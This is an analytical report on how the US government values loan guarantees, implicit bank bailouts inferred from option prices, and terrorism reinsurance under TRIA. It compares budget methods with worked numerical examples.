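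The amount of lending is uncertain too. For smaller programs, CBO uses the administration's plans. The administration planned $16 billion of Section 1703 loans for 2026 but later lowered the figure to $1 billion. For a related program, Section 1706, it planned $24.2 billion and later estimated $36 billion.

### Should the budget count market risk?

The two sides in this dispute can agree on every projected payment. In the $100 example, both would expect the government to pay $2 next year, but they disagree about whether the budget should record the guarantee's cost as $1.92 or $3.85.

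Supporters of fair value argue that taxpayers bear market risk whether or not it is included in the budget, and that leaving it out can make a neutral transaction look profitable. Suppose the government borrows $100 at 4 percent and uses it to buy, at the market price, a risky loan with an expected payoff of $106 in a year. Discounted at the Treasury rate, that payoff is worth $101.92, so FCRA procedures show a gain of $1.92, even though the government could resell the loan only for the $100 it paid.

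Budget officials have declined to count this kind of gain elsewhere. When Congress allowed a railroad workers' pension trust to buy stocks, OMB and CBO projected the trust's returns at roughly the Treasury rate. Falkenheim explains that if they had projected higher returns, the government would have seemed able to reduce the deficit just by buying private assets.

Supporters of FCRA argue that a budget should show how much money the government will collect and pay. Suppose the agency in the example raised its fee to $3.85, so that a fair-value budget showed the program breaking even. With interest, the fee would grow to $4 by the end of the year, but the government would expect to pay out only $2. Borrowers would be charged for a cost that the government, on average, does not pay. If the agency kept its old fee, Congress would have to appropriate money under fair-value budgeting that the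 program probably would not need.

They also point out that the government borrows at the Treasury rate and has collection powers that private lenders lack, such as withholding many kinds of federal payment from borrowers who default on federal loans. These arguments are weaker. The government borrows cheaply because taxpayers back its debts, and the effect of its collection powers should already be included in the projected recoveries that both measures use.

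The argument about cash is much harder to dismiss, because fair value includes an amount that the government does not expect to pay. The best reply is that average losses understate the cost of a risk when most of the losses come in recessions. To keep the debt projections accurate, Falkenheim also suggests that the budget could include a charge for market risk when Congress decides on a program, then reverse it in a separate account that already covers borrowing outside the deficit.

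FCRA's supporters reply that many other federal activities carry the same risk. In a recession, spending on unemployment benefits rises and tax revenue falls, but the budget adds no risk premium to either. Adding one only to credit would make a loan look more expensive than a benefit program that is just as exposed to the economy. Falkenheim answers that a guarantee is a contract, so a lender can sue if the government breaks it, whereas Congress can change most benefits before the government pays them. The 1990 Act already treats credit differently from other spending because of the long gap between promise and payment.

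FCRA estimates are also easier to check. An agency can compare projected defaults with actual ones and correct its model, but nobody observes what a private lender would have charged for the same loan. Falkenheim suggests the government could find out by occasionally selling some of its loans or buying private reinsurance for its guarantees, if enough bidders took part. In a 2016 report that CRS cites, GAO concluded that the current FCRA method was more appropriate for budget estimates.

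Critics also argue that fair-value estimates would be too volatile. Congress required market-risk adjustments for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the 2008 financial rescue. CBO's estimate of the program's cost fell from $356 billion in March 2009 to $31 billion in 2024. But borrowers repaid more than CBO had expected and the program changed, so an estimate at Treasury rates might also have fallen sharply. For ordinary credit programs, CBO uses long-term averages of the risk premium, so a crisis changes its estimates only slightly.

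Congress can decide that a guarantee with wide social benefits is worth a $1.35 subsidy, just as it decides that a grant is worth its cost. Higher cost estimates therefore need not discourage such lending, as some opponents worry they would. Fair value is the better measure for that decision because it puts the guarantee and the grant on the same scale, while FCRA is better for projecting how much the government will have to borrow.

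### Bills to require fair value

In April 2014, the House voted 230 to 165 for a bill that would have made fair value the official measure, but the Senate did not act on it. Similar bills also failed in 2015. That year, Congress adopted a budget resolution that required CBO to provide fair-value estimates for some credit programs when the budget committees asked for them.

The Fair-Value Accounting and Budget Act, a more recent and more limited proposal, would require CBO to give both FCRA and fair-value estimates for bills that affect federal credit, and would require OMB to report fair-value costs to the budget committees. Members have introduced versions of it in three successive Congresses, most recently as H.R. 1388. The National Taxpayers Union was still campaigning for it in early 2026. According to CRS, the bill would only add fair-value estimates alongside the FCRA ones, though the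 National Taxpayers Union at one point describes it as making fair value the official method.

CBO already publishes both figures for every credit program, so the bill would mainly make fair-value estimates routine when Congress considers new legislation. Falkenheim expects this extra information to affect spending decisions less than changing the official measure would. Agencies would still need appropriations only for the FCRA cost.

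### Insurance outside the Act

The 1990 Act does not cover most federal insurance. Its definition of a loan guarantee excludes deposit insurance, and pension and flood insurance do not guarantee loans. The budget generally records these programs on a cash basis, and Congress judges changes to them by their effect on cash flows over the next ten years.

Suppose Congress creates an insurance policy that costs the buyer $10 today and has an expected government payment of $20 in twelve years. The ten-year cash estimate shows a saving of $10 because the payment falls outside the ten years. Accrual accounting instead records the lifetime cost when the government makes the promise. At a Treasury rate of 4 percent, the payment is worth $12.49 today, so the policy costs the government $2.49. Applying a loss multiple of 2 to include market risk raises that cost to $14.98. Moving insurance to accrual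 accounting would therefore correct the timing, but whether to include market risk would remain a separate decision.

Proposals to make this change go back to the early 1990s. In 1992, GAO and CBO both found problems with a plan to put deposit, pension and other insurance on an accrual basis, but supported further work on the idea. In 1997, GAO recommended that agencies report the expected cost of the risks they had taken on alongside the cash figures, so that Congress could see how reliable the estimates were before using them. A 1999 bill, H.R. 853, would have required a trial period of this kind before the estimates entered the budget, but it did not become law.

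CBO's *Cash and Accrual Measures in Federal Budgeting* (2018) sets out three tests for when accrual estimates are worth using: cash figures must give an incomplete picture of the cost, the government's commitment must be firm, and analysts must be able to project the payments accurately enough. CBO thought a limited number of insurance programs might benefit from accrual estimates. Its *Measuring the Costs of Federal Insurance Programs* (2018) examines deposit, flood and pension insurance and describes options for using accrual estimates more widely.

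In the first of these studies, CBO describes three general approaches without recommending one. Congress could put a program fully on an accrual basis, as it did with credit. The official deficit would include the program's lifetime cost, but agencies would need new accounts and regular re-estimates. Or Congress could use accrual estimates only to enforce its own limits on new legislation and leave the rest of the budget on a cash basis. This would be less work, but a bill could meet one set of limits and violate the other, because the administration enforces separate limits that would still use cash estimates.

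The third approach is to publish accrual estimates as extra information. Congress could still count the $10 saving in the example, but lawmakers would see the $2.49 cost next to it. They could also compare the estimates with later claims before deciding whether to rely on them, though this could take decades for insurance against rare disasters.

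## The guarantee to the banking sector inferred from option prices

Neither budget rule includes the cost of a rescue that investors expect but no law guarantees. In *Too-Systemic-To-Fail*, Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2011) argued that during the 2007–2009 crisis investors expected the US government to rescue the financial sector as a whole, even if it let individual banks fail. They inferred this from the prices of ordinary stock options, whereas Merton's formula treats the guarantee itself as the option. They changed the model for the published version, *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (2016), and got a much smaller estimate.

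### Insuring each bank or the whole sector

An investor who owns shares in every bank can insure them against a crash by buying either a basket of puts, one on each bank, or a single put on an index of all the banks. If the strikes in the basket add up to the strike of the index put, the basket always pays at least as much, because it pays when any bank falls below its strike, while in the index stronger banks can offset that fall. The basket therefore costs at least as much as the index put, and the difference in cost is called the basket-index put spread.

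Suppose two banks' shares trade at $50 each, and the index is the sum of the two share prices. The put on each bank has a strike of $40, and the put on the index has a strike of $80. The table ignores interest and uses risk-neutral probabilities. In all other outcomes, both banks stay above $40.

| Outcome | Probability | Share prices | Basket pays | Index put pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank crashes | 2% | $20 and $50 | $20 | $10 |
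| Sector crashes, no rescue | 1% | $0 and $20 | $60 | $60 |
| Sector crashes, rescue holds the index at $50 | 1% | $0 and $50 | $40 | $30 |

Without a rescue, the basket costs $1.00 (2 percent of $20 plus 1 percent of $60) and the index put costs $0.80. If investors expect the rescue, the basket costs $0.80 and the index put $0.50. Both become cheaper, but the gap widens from 20 to 30 cents, or from 25 to 60 percent of the index put's price.

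A crisis that hits all banks at once should have the opposite effect and narrow the spread, other things equal. If both banks in the first row fell to $35, the index put would still pay $10, but the basket would too, so without a rescue the gap would disappear.

Calculating the value of the guarantee from the spread requires a model of how share prices behave, because the spread does not measure that value directly. In the example, the rescue lowers the price of the index put by 30 cents but widens the spread by only 10 cents. If the rescue instead left each bank at $25, the index put would still cost $0.50, but the basket would cost $0.70, so the spread would stay at 20 cents.

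### Prices from 2003 to 2009

Kelly and colleagues used daily prices from January 2003 to June 2009 for options on nine exchange-traded funds and on the companies in them. The funds divide the companies in the S&P 500 stock index by sector. The financial fund held about 90 banks and insurers, according to slides on the work by Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh. Option maturities ranged from 30 to 730 days, but the main results use one-year options. In the published version, the index put had a strike low enough that its chance of paying out was roughly 25 percent. The spread is the price gap divided by the strike of the index put, in cents per dollar insured.

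| Financial sector | Working paper, 2011 | Published version, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread before the crisis | 0.8 cents | 1.4 cents |
| Average spread during the crisis | 3.8 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Highest spread | 12.5 cents | 12.4 cents |
| Highest spread as a share of the index put's price | 70% | 69% |
| Estimated value of the guarantee | Up to half of the sector's market value | $282 billion, or 16.4% of market value |

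The two versions report nearly the same peak, but their averages differ more. The published abstract still describes the increase as fourfold, although the rise from 1.4 to 4.6 cents is about 3.3-fold.

On March 9, 2009, the day of the published peak, insuring a dollar of financial shares cost about 18 cents with the index put and about 30 cents with the basket. Before August 2007, the spread between the two had never exceeded 3.3 cents. In the other sectors, the average spread rose only from 2.4 to 3.3 cents. The same spread for financial call options, which pay when shares rise, increased from 1.6 to 2.1 cents, so the unusual change was in the price of protection against a crash.

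### Could ordinary risk explain the spread?

Bank shares became more volatile and more correlated in the crisis. The average correlation between financial shares rose from 0.49 to 0.67, with a peak of 0.84, while the yearly volatility of the financial index rose from 15 to 68 percent. Higher volatility widens the spread, because it affects single shares more than a diversified index, but higher correlation narrows it.

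When Kelly and colleagues put both changes into the Black-Scholes model, it predicted a 1.3-cent rise in the spread. The actual rise was 3.2 cents, leaving 1.9 cents unexplained. The model also missed 0.8 cents of the rise in other sectors, so some of its error was not specific to finance. After they subtracted the model's errors for call options and for other sectors, 1.5 cents remained.

Neither allowing share prices to jump suddenly nor assuming that investors had become more afraid of a general crash helped explain the rise in the spread. That fear raises the price of the index put by more than the price of the basket, because the basket also insures against risk that investors can diversify away. At the level of risk aversion that best fit the price of index puts in the crisis, the unexplained rise in the spread grew to 2.7 cents.

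As a check, Kelly and colleagues looked at technology shares after March 2000, which fell 82 percent from peak to trough, about as much as financial shares did later. Nobody expected the government to rescue technology companies. The technology spread averaged 5.6 cents, more than the financial spread in the later crisis, but the Black-Scholes model predicted 6.1 cents. So a crash alone does not produce a spread wider than the model predicts.

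### From the spread to $282 billion

To value the guarantee, Kelly and colleagues added a floor to the model with jumps. In this version, the government prevents the financial index from losing more than a certain percentage in a year, though any single bank can still fail. A maximum loss of 36 percent fit the option prices best. With this floor, the model predicted a 2.8-cent rise in the put spread, compared with 0.6 cents without it.

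The model with the floor matches the rise in the put spread better than its level. It gives an average put spread of 0.6 cents before the crisis and 3.4 cents during it, compared with actual averages of 1.4 and 4.6 cents. It also overstates the call spread by 1.3 cents in both periods, while the model without a floor comes within 0.2 cents. Overall, adding the floor reduces the sum of squared errors by 37 percent.

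Kelly and colleagues then removed the floor and kept all other risks the same. The price of the index put rose from 7.2 to 26.6 cents per dollar insured, so the guarantee had lowered the cost of crash insurance by 73 percent. Scaled up to the whole financial sector, the difference was worth $282 billion on average. Kelly and colleagues describe this in some places as an average during the crisis and in others as an average over the whole sample. The 7.2 cents matches the model's average price from 2003 to 2009, not its crisis average of 12.2 cents, so the $282 billion average probably includes the calm years too.

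This estimate depends heavily on sector-wide losses beyond a 36 percent fall in the index. In the model, the floor absorbs those losses, so they do not affect the price of any option. Kelly and colleagues infer how large the losses would have been without the floor by assuming that sector-wide jumps have the same size distribution as jumps in a single bank's shares. They report that relaxing their restrictions on the jumps does not change their main conclusions, but they call the dollar estimates coarse.

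The index also fell further than the floor allows. Two consecutive years of 36 percent losses would have cut it by 59 percent, but it fell by 83 percent in 20 months. Investors may have expected protection that never came, or the model may have the wrong kind of floor. Kelly and colleagues tried a floor at a fixed index level of $6, which fit the peak of the spread better, but they chose that level knowing the index had bottomed out at $6.18.

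Earlier versions had different floors and values. In a conference version, Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh got the best match with a maximum loss of 55 percent. The 2011 estimate of up to half the sector's value came from a model of how the guarantee affects the share price itself, including the lower return investors demand from protected shares. It is not directly comparable to the $282 billion, which is the value of one year's subsidy to crash insurance.

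Applying the published method to other sectors gives a rough idea of its margin of error. The method yields an estimated subsidy of $24.7 billion for makers of consumer staples and $20.4 billion for utilities, although neither result is statistically significant. The only significant result outside finance is $25.1 billion for the sector that includes the carmakers, which the government did rescue.

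### Problems in the options market

Options can also be cheap because they are hard to sell, because buyers doubt that sellers will pay, or because traders lack the money to correct a wrong price. Kelly and colleagues consider each possibility.

Thin trading seems unlikely to explain the put spread, although one-year puts with low strikes trade little and their buying and selling prices can be far apart. Options on the financial index were easier to trade than index options on other sectors, and trading in index puts improved during the crisis by more than trading in puts on single banks. That should have made the index puts more expensive rather than cheaper. Calls were about as easy to trade as puts, yet the call spread barely moved. The put spread also remained large when Kelly and colleagues calculated it with the least favorable combination of buying and selling prices.

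Counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a contract won't pay, is a more plausible explanation for the spread, but the evidence is mostly against it. A put on the financial index pays most when the financial system is collapsing, which is when its seller is most likely to be in trouble. However, a AAA-rated central clearing house backed the options in the study. It collected collateral from sellers every day and did not have to use its emergency fund in the crisis. Daily collateral should also make counterparty risk proportionally more important for short-dated options than for long-dated ones, but the spread grew roughly with the square root of an option's maturity, as it would if it reflected the risk of the shares. Finally, news that made a bank rescue more likely should have reassured buyers and narrowed the spread, but the spread generally widened.

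Mispricing is harder to rule out. Kelly and colleagues argue that a trader could bet against a wide spread with relatively little capital, by buying the index put and selling the basket. But the trader loses money if a few banks crash while the rest hold up. Riskless trading only keeps the basket from being cheaper than the index put, and doesn't stop the spread from getting too wide. In a crisis, few traders may want to sell crash insurance on dozens of banks.

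Their evidence on short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall) is stronger. Restrictions on it could have pushed pessimistic investors into buying puts on single banks. But the ban on shorting about 800 financial stocks lasted only from September 19 to October 8, 2008, and exempted options market makers. Changes in the fees for borrowing financial shares also had almost no correlation with changes in the spread.

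### The leverage objection

The most important later criticism, made by Bai, Goldstein and Yang in *The leverage effect and the basket-index put spread* (2019), is that the models that failed to explain the spread make assumptions directly about share prices. In theory, a model should start with a company's assets and derive the behavior of its shares from them, as Merton's did for banks.

A bank's shares become riskier as they fall. If a bank has $100 of assets and $90 of debt, and its shares are worth the $10 difference, a 1 percent change in the assets moves the shares by 10 percent. If the assets fall to $97, the shares are worth $7, and another 1 percent change in the assets moves them by almost 14 percent. This leverage effect makes very large falls in the shares more likely, which raises the price of puts. Bai, Goldstein and Yang find that it raises the price of puts on single banks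 more than the price of index puts, which widens the spread between them. They also find that differences in the effect between companies and over time explain option prices well.

The technology crash doesn't settle the question, because technology companies generally have much less debt than banks. The timing of the peak doesn't settle it either. In March 2009, bank shares were near their lowest point, so leverage was extreme, but investors also had strong reasons to think about a rescue. Kelly and colleagues have better evidence from differences between banks. After adjusting for volatility and leverage, they found that puts on the largest tenth of financial firms cost about half a cent less per dollar insured than puts on the others during the crisis, with no such difference before it. This is evidence that investors expected the government to favor large banks, but it doesn't show how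 much of the basket-index spread came from a guarantee to the whole sector.

### How the spread moved on rescue news

Kelly and colleagues also examined 14 government announcements and other events between March 2008 and March 2009. They judged that seven made a rescue of shareholders more likely and seven made it less likely. They then measured the change in the spread over the five days after each event, subtracting the model's prediction and the change in other sectors. On average, the spread rose by 0.75 cents, or 31 percent of its average level, after the events in the first group and fell by 0.89 cents, or 38 percent, after those in the second.

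The largest increase, 2.9 cents, followed the March 2009 launch of a Federal Reserve and Treasury program to finance purchases of asset-backed securities. The largest decrease followed the Treasury's announcement on October 14, 2008, that it would spend up to $250 billion on preferred shares in financial institutions. That plan gave the banks capital but diluted their existing shareholders. In the 2011 version, the largest increase was instead after Congress approved the Troubled Asset Relief Program in October 2008. Even so, *What Option Markets Imply About Sector-Wide Government Guarantees* (2011), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that the program, which mostly bought preferred shares, did not reassure investors at first. According to the summary, the guarantee became valuable only when the Treasury and the Federal Reserve explicitly announced programs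 to buy troubled assets such as mortgage-backed securities.

These results are the best evidence against the liquidity and short-selling explanations, which give no obvious reason for the spread to rise on good news for shareholders and fall on bad news. They are weaker evidence against the leverage effect, because investors can also take an offer of help as a sign that banks are in worse shape than they had thought. The 14 tests are also not all independent. The House rejected the rescue bill on September 29, 2008, and passed a revised version on October 3, and the Federal Reserve expanded its lending on October 6, so the five-day periods after these events overlap.

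### What the method measures and needs

The method measures the value to shareholders of the protection they expect, which can differ greatly from the cost to taxpayers. For example, the estimated benefit fell in response to the Treasury's $250 billion plan, even though the plan committed public money to the banks. The sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns for $2 a share and the government's takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also count as unfavorable events, although they protected creditors. A full estimate of the implicit guarantee would have to include its value to creditors, which could be larger.

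Credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against a company's default, can't fill this gap in the same way. The standard swap index is a weighted average of the contracts on its members, so it gives no separate price for insuring the group. Individual contracts still provide some evidence. During the crisis, insuring the debt of large financial firms cost less than insuring that of smaller ones, after adjusting for leverage and volatility.

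An expected rescue also distorts other estimates that use share or option prices. Kelly and colleagues warn that crash insurance on the sector can become cheaper because a rescue is more likely, which an analyst could mistake for a fall in risk. Similarly, option models of deposit insurance that infer the riskiness of a bank's assets from its shares can understate that risk if shareholders expect protection.

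The method requires actively traded options on both the individual firms and an index of the sector, with matching strikes and maturities. The index must also consist mainly of firms that the guarantee would cover, which matters for any attempt to apply the method to frontier AI developers. Even for US financial firms, data on sector options begin only in 1999, so Kelly and colleagues had just one banking crisis to study.

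## Federal reinsurance of terrorism losses

The federal government reinsures terrorism losses, meaning that it insures insurers against them. Analysts cannot estimate the program's cost from market prices or past payouts, because nobody trades options on terrorism losses and the program has never paid a claim. CBO nevertheless estimates the cost, and its recent estimates show the program saving the government money.

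Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, commercial insurance policies normally covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). Congress meant the program to last three years but has extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, and the government reimburses part of their losses after a large attack. The government charges nothing in advance and recovers some or all of its money afterwards.

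### Two attacks under the Act's rules

The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office sets out the rules in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and certified attacks cause at least $200 million of insured losses in a calendar year. Each insurer then bears its own losses up to a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business. This deductible is the government's attachment point, the loss at which its coverage begins. Above it, the government pays 80 percent and the insurer 20 percent. Once the year's insured losses reach $100 billion, counting both shares, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything more.

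After an attack, the Treasury recovers government payouts through a surcharge on all commercial policies in the covered lines, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. This is called recoupment. The amount the Treasury must recoup depends on the retention amount, which is the average of insurers' combined deductibles over three years and is $58.7 billion for 2026. The Treasury takes the smaller of the retention amount and the total insured loss, subtracts what insurers have paid out of their own funds, and must collect 140 percent of the difference. It may choose to recoup the rest of its payments as well.

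In 2026, the Federal Insurance Office asked insurers what they would lose in a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia. Their estimates totaled $14.6 billion. The table shows how the federal reinsurance rules would apply to that attack and to a hypothetical attack causing $80 billion in losses for insurers that collect $150 billion of the covered premiums. Amounts are rounded and in billions of dollars.

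| | Data-center attack | $80 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers and their private reinsurers, within deductibles | 8.5 | 30.0 |
| Insurers and their private reinsurers, 20% share above deductibles | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| Government, 80% share above deductibles | 4.8 | 40.0 |
| Mandatory recoupment | 6.8 | 26.2 |
| Government's final cost | −1.9 | 13.8 |

After the smaller attack, the government recoups 140 percent of what it paid, a gain of $1.9 billion. After the larger one, insurers have paid $40 billion, so mandatory recoupment applies only to the $18.7 billion between that and the retention amount. The Treasury could recoup the other $21.3 billion through an optional surcharge, but the law limits that surcharge to 3 percent of premiums. On the $327 billion of premiums that insurers collected in the covered lines in 2025, it would raise about $10 billion a year.

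The government's share depends heavily on which insurers bear the losses. If the $80 billion loss had been spread across all insurers in proportion to their premiums, their deductibles would have absorbed about $65 billion, and the government would have paid about $12 billion instead of $40 billion. In the Ashburn scenario, the government pays 48 percent of the losses of captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves, and 26 percent of other insurers' losses. Captives collect few premiums relative to the risks they cover, so their deductibles are low.

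### An expected cost without a loss record

Insurers that lack a record of claims rely on catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible disasters and estimate the damage from each. For hurricanes, these models use data on past storms, topography, building types and repair costs. Even so, estimates of the same risk can vary substantially between models, as Collier, Keys and Mulder (2026) note in *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer*. A terrorism model can similarly estimate the damage from a truck bomb at a given address. The yearly chance of such an attack is much harder to estimate. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2017) cites the lack of similar attacks and the difficulty of predicting what terrorists intend. Modelers therefore base the probabilities largely on judgment.

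CBO assigns a probability to losses of every size, including the large probability of no loss in a given year, and calculates the average. CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*, written just after the program lapsed at the end of 2014, puts expected losses in 2015 from attacks that TRIA would have covered at about $2.1 billion. That average is consistent with one attack as costly as September 11 every 21 years and no other losses, but also with many other patterns that would have very different costs to the government. CBO had lowered its estimate since 2007, as had some commercial modelers.

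The legal cap also limits what the estimate covers. Losses in one modeling firm's worst scenarios for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks reach $625 billion, more than six times the cap. Many property policies exclude such attacks, but workers' compensation policies must cover them. CBO expects large uninsured losses to lead to demands for government aid, as they did after 2001. Any such aid would be in addition to the program's cost.

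### How a catastrophic exposure scores as a saving

| CBO estimate | Federal spending | Revenue from recoupment | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, for a seven-year extension | $7.7 billion | About $6.7 billion | Cost of about $1 billion |
| 2014, for a six-year extension, first ten years | $3.0 billion | $3.5 billion | Saving of about $450 million |
| 2026, for the House bill extending the program to 2034 | Several billion dollars | Several billion dollars | Saving of more than $1 billion |

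The 2007 estimate showed a cost because the retention amount was then only $27.5 billion. CBO thought that losses could exceed that amount, though very rarely, and did not expect the Treasury to recoup more than the law required. The 2014 bill, whose main terms became law in January 2015, raised the retention amount in steps to about $50 billion. CBO concluded that the government would then recover all its spending in almost all cases, at least in principle. The bill also raised the recoupment rate from 133 to 140 percent.

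Suppose the only possible attacks are the two in the earlier table, and that in any year the data-center attack has a 4 percent chance of happening and the $80 billion attack a 0.1 percent chance. The government would then spend an average of $234 million a year and recoup an average of $298 million, saving $64 million, even though it could lose $13.8 billion in a single year. Small changes to the example would turn the average saving into an average loss.

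| Change to the example | Expected net cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | −$64 million |
| $80 billion attack has a 1% chance | $61 million |
| Recoupment at 100% instead of 140% | $21 million |
| One-in-three chance that Congress cancels recoupment | $35 million |
| Policyholders deduct the surcharges from taxes at 21% | −$1 million |

CBO's actual estimates are similarly sensitive. At a recoupment rate of 100 percent, the 2014 bill would have cost about $900 million on net. If the Treasury had been able to spread recoupment over the ten years after an attack, instead of finishing by 2024, the cost within the ten-year budget period would have been about $1 billion higher, though the total over all years would have been roughly the same. Part of the reported saving also came from timing, because claims can take years to settle. The saving was only about $120 million after including the $330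 million that CBO expected the government to spend after 2024.

According to CBO, as cited by GAO, the extra 40 percent makes up for the income tax that the government loses when businesses deduct the surcharges, and gives the government some compensation for bearing the risk. That compensation is not based on any calculation of what investors would charge. GAO found no substantive discussion of the 40 percent in the legislative record.

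Recoupment also depends on Congress keeping the rules in place after an attack. In *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, a CBO working paper that also compares cash and accrual estimates, Beider and Torregrosa (2020) found that the program saves money on average but could have a net cost if an attack led Congress to change the rules. Congress could well do so, because the surcharge would fall on every business with a commercial policy, including those that never bought terrorism cover, at a time when the economy might already be weak. The saving in the example disappears if the chance of cancellation is more than about one in five.

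### What the free cover is worth

GAO estimated the subsidy from what private reinsurers would charge for the government's promise. Reinsurers who covered other countries' terrorism programs generally charged 2 to 3 percent of the amount insured. GAO applied 2.5 percent to about $65 billion, its estimate of the most the government could have to pay, and got a subsidy of up to $1.6 billion a year. This figure assumes that everyone expects the government to recoup none of its losses, and the subsidy falls to zero if everyone expects it to recoup them all.

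The upper figure extrapolates from Australia's program, which bought just under $2 billion of reinsurance in 2014, less than a thirtieth of the amount in GAO's calculation. The rates on the program's six layers of cover fell from 5.5 percent to 1.85 percent as the attachment point rose. At the lowest rate, the US cover would cost about $1.2 billion a year. But reinsurers might charge more in the United States, where they may see a greater risk of attack, and GAO doubted that they had enough capital to sell this much cover at any price.

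CBO's estimate of federal spending under the 2014 bill, before recoupment, comes to about $550 million for each year of coverage. That is the average payout, while GAO's $1.6 billion, almost three times as high, is a market price. Some of the gap may reflect different views of the risk, but a private reinsurer would charge well above the average payout even if it agreed with CBO's probabilities.

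Even if the subsidy were zero, some policyholders would pay for cover that others receive. With full recoupment, a warehouse owner in a small town helps to pay for losses from an attack on a Manhattan skyscraper, even if the warehouse has no terrorism cover. GAO noted this transfer between policyholders but did not estimate its size. CBO points out that the transfer also weakens the incentive to build in safer places or spend money on security, because the skyscraper's premium does not include the government's share of the risk.

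The government could avoid both problems by charging for the cover in advance, but then it would have to set a price. CBO suggests that the government buy private reinsurance for part of its layer, as Australia does, to find out what the market would charge. Britain instead charges insurers a percentage of their terrorism premiums, which it had recently raised from 10 to 50 percent. The size of that increase suggests that a government has little guidance when it picks the percentage itself.

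### Why reinsurers charge more than the expected loss

In standard finance theory, investors want extra return only for market risk. Hurricane losses are largely unrelated to the wider economy, so insurance against them should cost about the expected loss plus expenses. Reinsurers charge considerably more. Collier and colleagues explain that reinsurers have to hold enough capital to pay claims after a severe disaster, and the investors who provide that capital want a return.

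Suppose a reinsurer promises to pay $100 million if a hurricane with a 1 percent yearly chance strikes a city. The expected loss is $1 million, but the reinsurer needs $100 million on hand, which it keeps in Treasury bonds. Investors could buy those bonds themselves, so they want a higher return for holding them through the reinsurer, which has to pay managers' salaries and tax on the interest. If they want 3 percentage points more than the bonds yield, the premium has to be about $3.9 million. Of this, $2.9 million is the charge for capital, even though the hurricane is unrelated to the economy.

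The capital charge falls if the reinsurer can use the same capital to back several promises. If it made ten such promises in cities whose hurricanes are independent, $200 million would cover the losses in all but about one year in 9,000, and the premium for each promise would fall to about $1.6 million. If one storm could hit all ten cities, the reinsurer would need $1 billion, and the premium would stay at $3.9 million. The capital charge therefore depends on a risk's correlation with the reinsurer's other risks, unlike the risk premium, which depends on its correlation with the economy.

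Reinsurers also charge for uncertainty, because one bad estimate can bankrupt them. Hurricane Andrew cost insurers $15 billion in 1992 and made 11 of them insolvent. The charge should be particularly large for terrorism, since nobody can check the probabilities against experience.

The cost of capital also changes over time. Collier and colleagues report that the price of catastrophe reinsurance per dollar of cover roughly doubled between 2017 and 2024, after large losses and poor returns. An analyst who valued a government guarantee at a reinsurer's 2023 price would have included that year's unusually high cost of capital.

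Whether the charge for capital belongs in the cost of a federal guarantee depends on what the analyst wants to measure. Policyholders who get free cover save the whole market price, including that charge. But the government can borrow after the hurricane instead of keeping $100 million in reserve, so its own cost is closer to the expected loss. A very large terrorist attack is a harder case because it might cause a recession. Taxpayers would then bear some market risk, which borrowing after the attack does not remove.

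### The US Re proposal and its critics

Collier and colleagues want to use the government's borrowing power to make home insurance cheaper. Average premiums rose by 28 percent after inflation between 2017 and 2024, to about $2,700 a year. Their proposed federal reinsurer, US Re, would sell cover against the most extreme weather disasters to insurers and private reinsurers. Unlike TRIA, it would charge in advance, at a price that includes expected losses, expenses and a smaller charge for capital than a private reinsurer needs. Homeowners in dangerous places would still pay for their higher expected losses, which would give them a reason to strengthen their houses or build elsewhere.

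R Street Institute replies in *Why a Federal Reinsurer Remains a Bad Idea* that reinsurers have plenty of capital ($805 billion, plus $120 billion in alternatives such as catastrophe bonds). It adds that reinsurers can already buy cover for their own most extreme risks, and that about $32 billion of private capital entered the market after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. These figures are good evidence against a lasting shortage, but they do not show that capital is cheap, and the proposal depends on the government being able to provide it for less.

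The Reinsurance Association of America, a trade group whose members would compete with US Re, argues that premiums are rising because of actual losses. It also says a federal reinsurer would shift costs to taxpayers in low-risk areas, as Musselwhite (2026) reports in *Reinsurance Association of America rejects ‘US Re’ proposal*. If US Re charged the full expected loss, it would not shift average losses to taxpayers, but they would still pay if a disaster's losses exceeded the premiums collected. Collier and colleagues accept that US Re would not reduce the part of the increase that comes from more frequent storms or higher building costs. The disagreement is about how large the rest of the increase is. In *A Federal Reinsurer Could Help*, the environmental group NRDC agrees with Collier and colleagues that limits on reinsurers' capital explain a significant share of it.

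R Street's warning about underpricing is the most serious objection. Politicians have kept prices too low in existing programs such as federal flood insurance, and private reinsurers cannot compete with a government that charges less than the expected loss. Collier and colleagues share this worry and want US Re to set its prices independently, but they observe that federal agencies have been losing political independence, which makes this harder. It would be harder still for terrorism, because nobody could show from past claims that a price was too low.

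### Premiums so far and the 2026 renewal

The Treasury has never certified an attack under TRIA, and the program has paid nothing. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers earned $64.1 billion in premiums for their own share of terrorism risk from 2003 to 2025, plus $13.1 billion earned by captive insurers, for a total of $77.2 billion. The Congressional Research Service gives a total of $73.2 billion, which is also a Treasury figure.

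None of these premiums paid for the federal layer. GAO found that insurers do not consider the government's share of losses when they set prices, because they do not bear it. The premiums average about $3.4 billion a year, but they are not all profit, since insurers had expenses and had to hold capital against an attack. In CBO's estimates from 2014 and 2015, insurers' own share of expected losses was roughly $1.6 billion a year, so they seem to have charged about twice the average loss. The comparison is rough, because CBO's estimate changed over time and insurers include about a third of terrorism cover in their policies without a separate charge.

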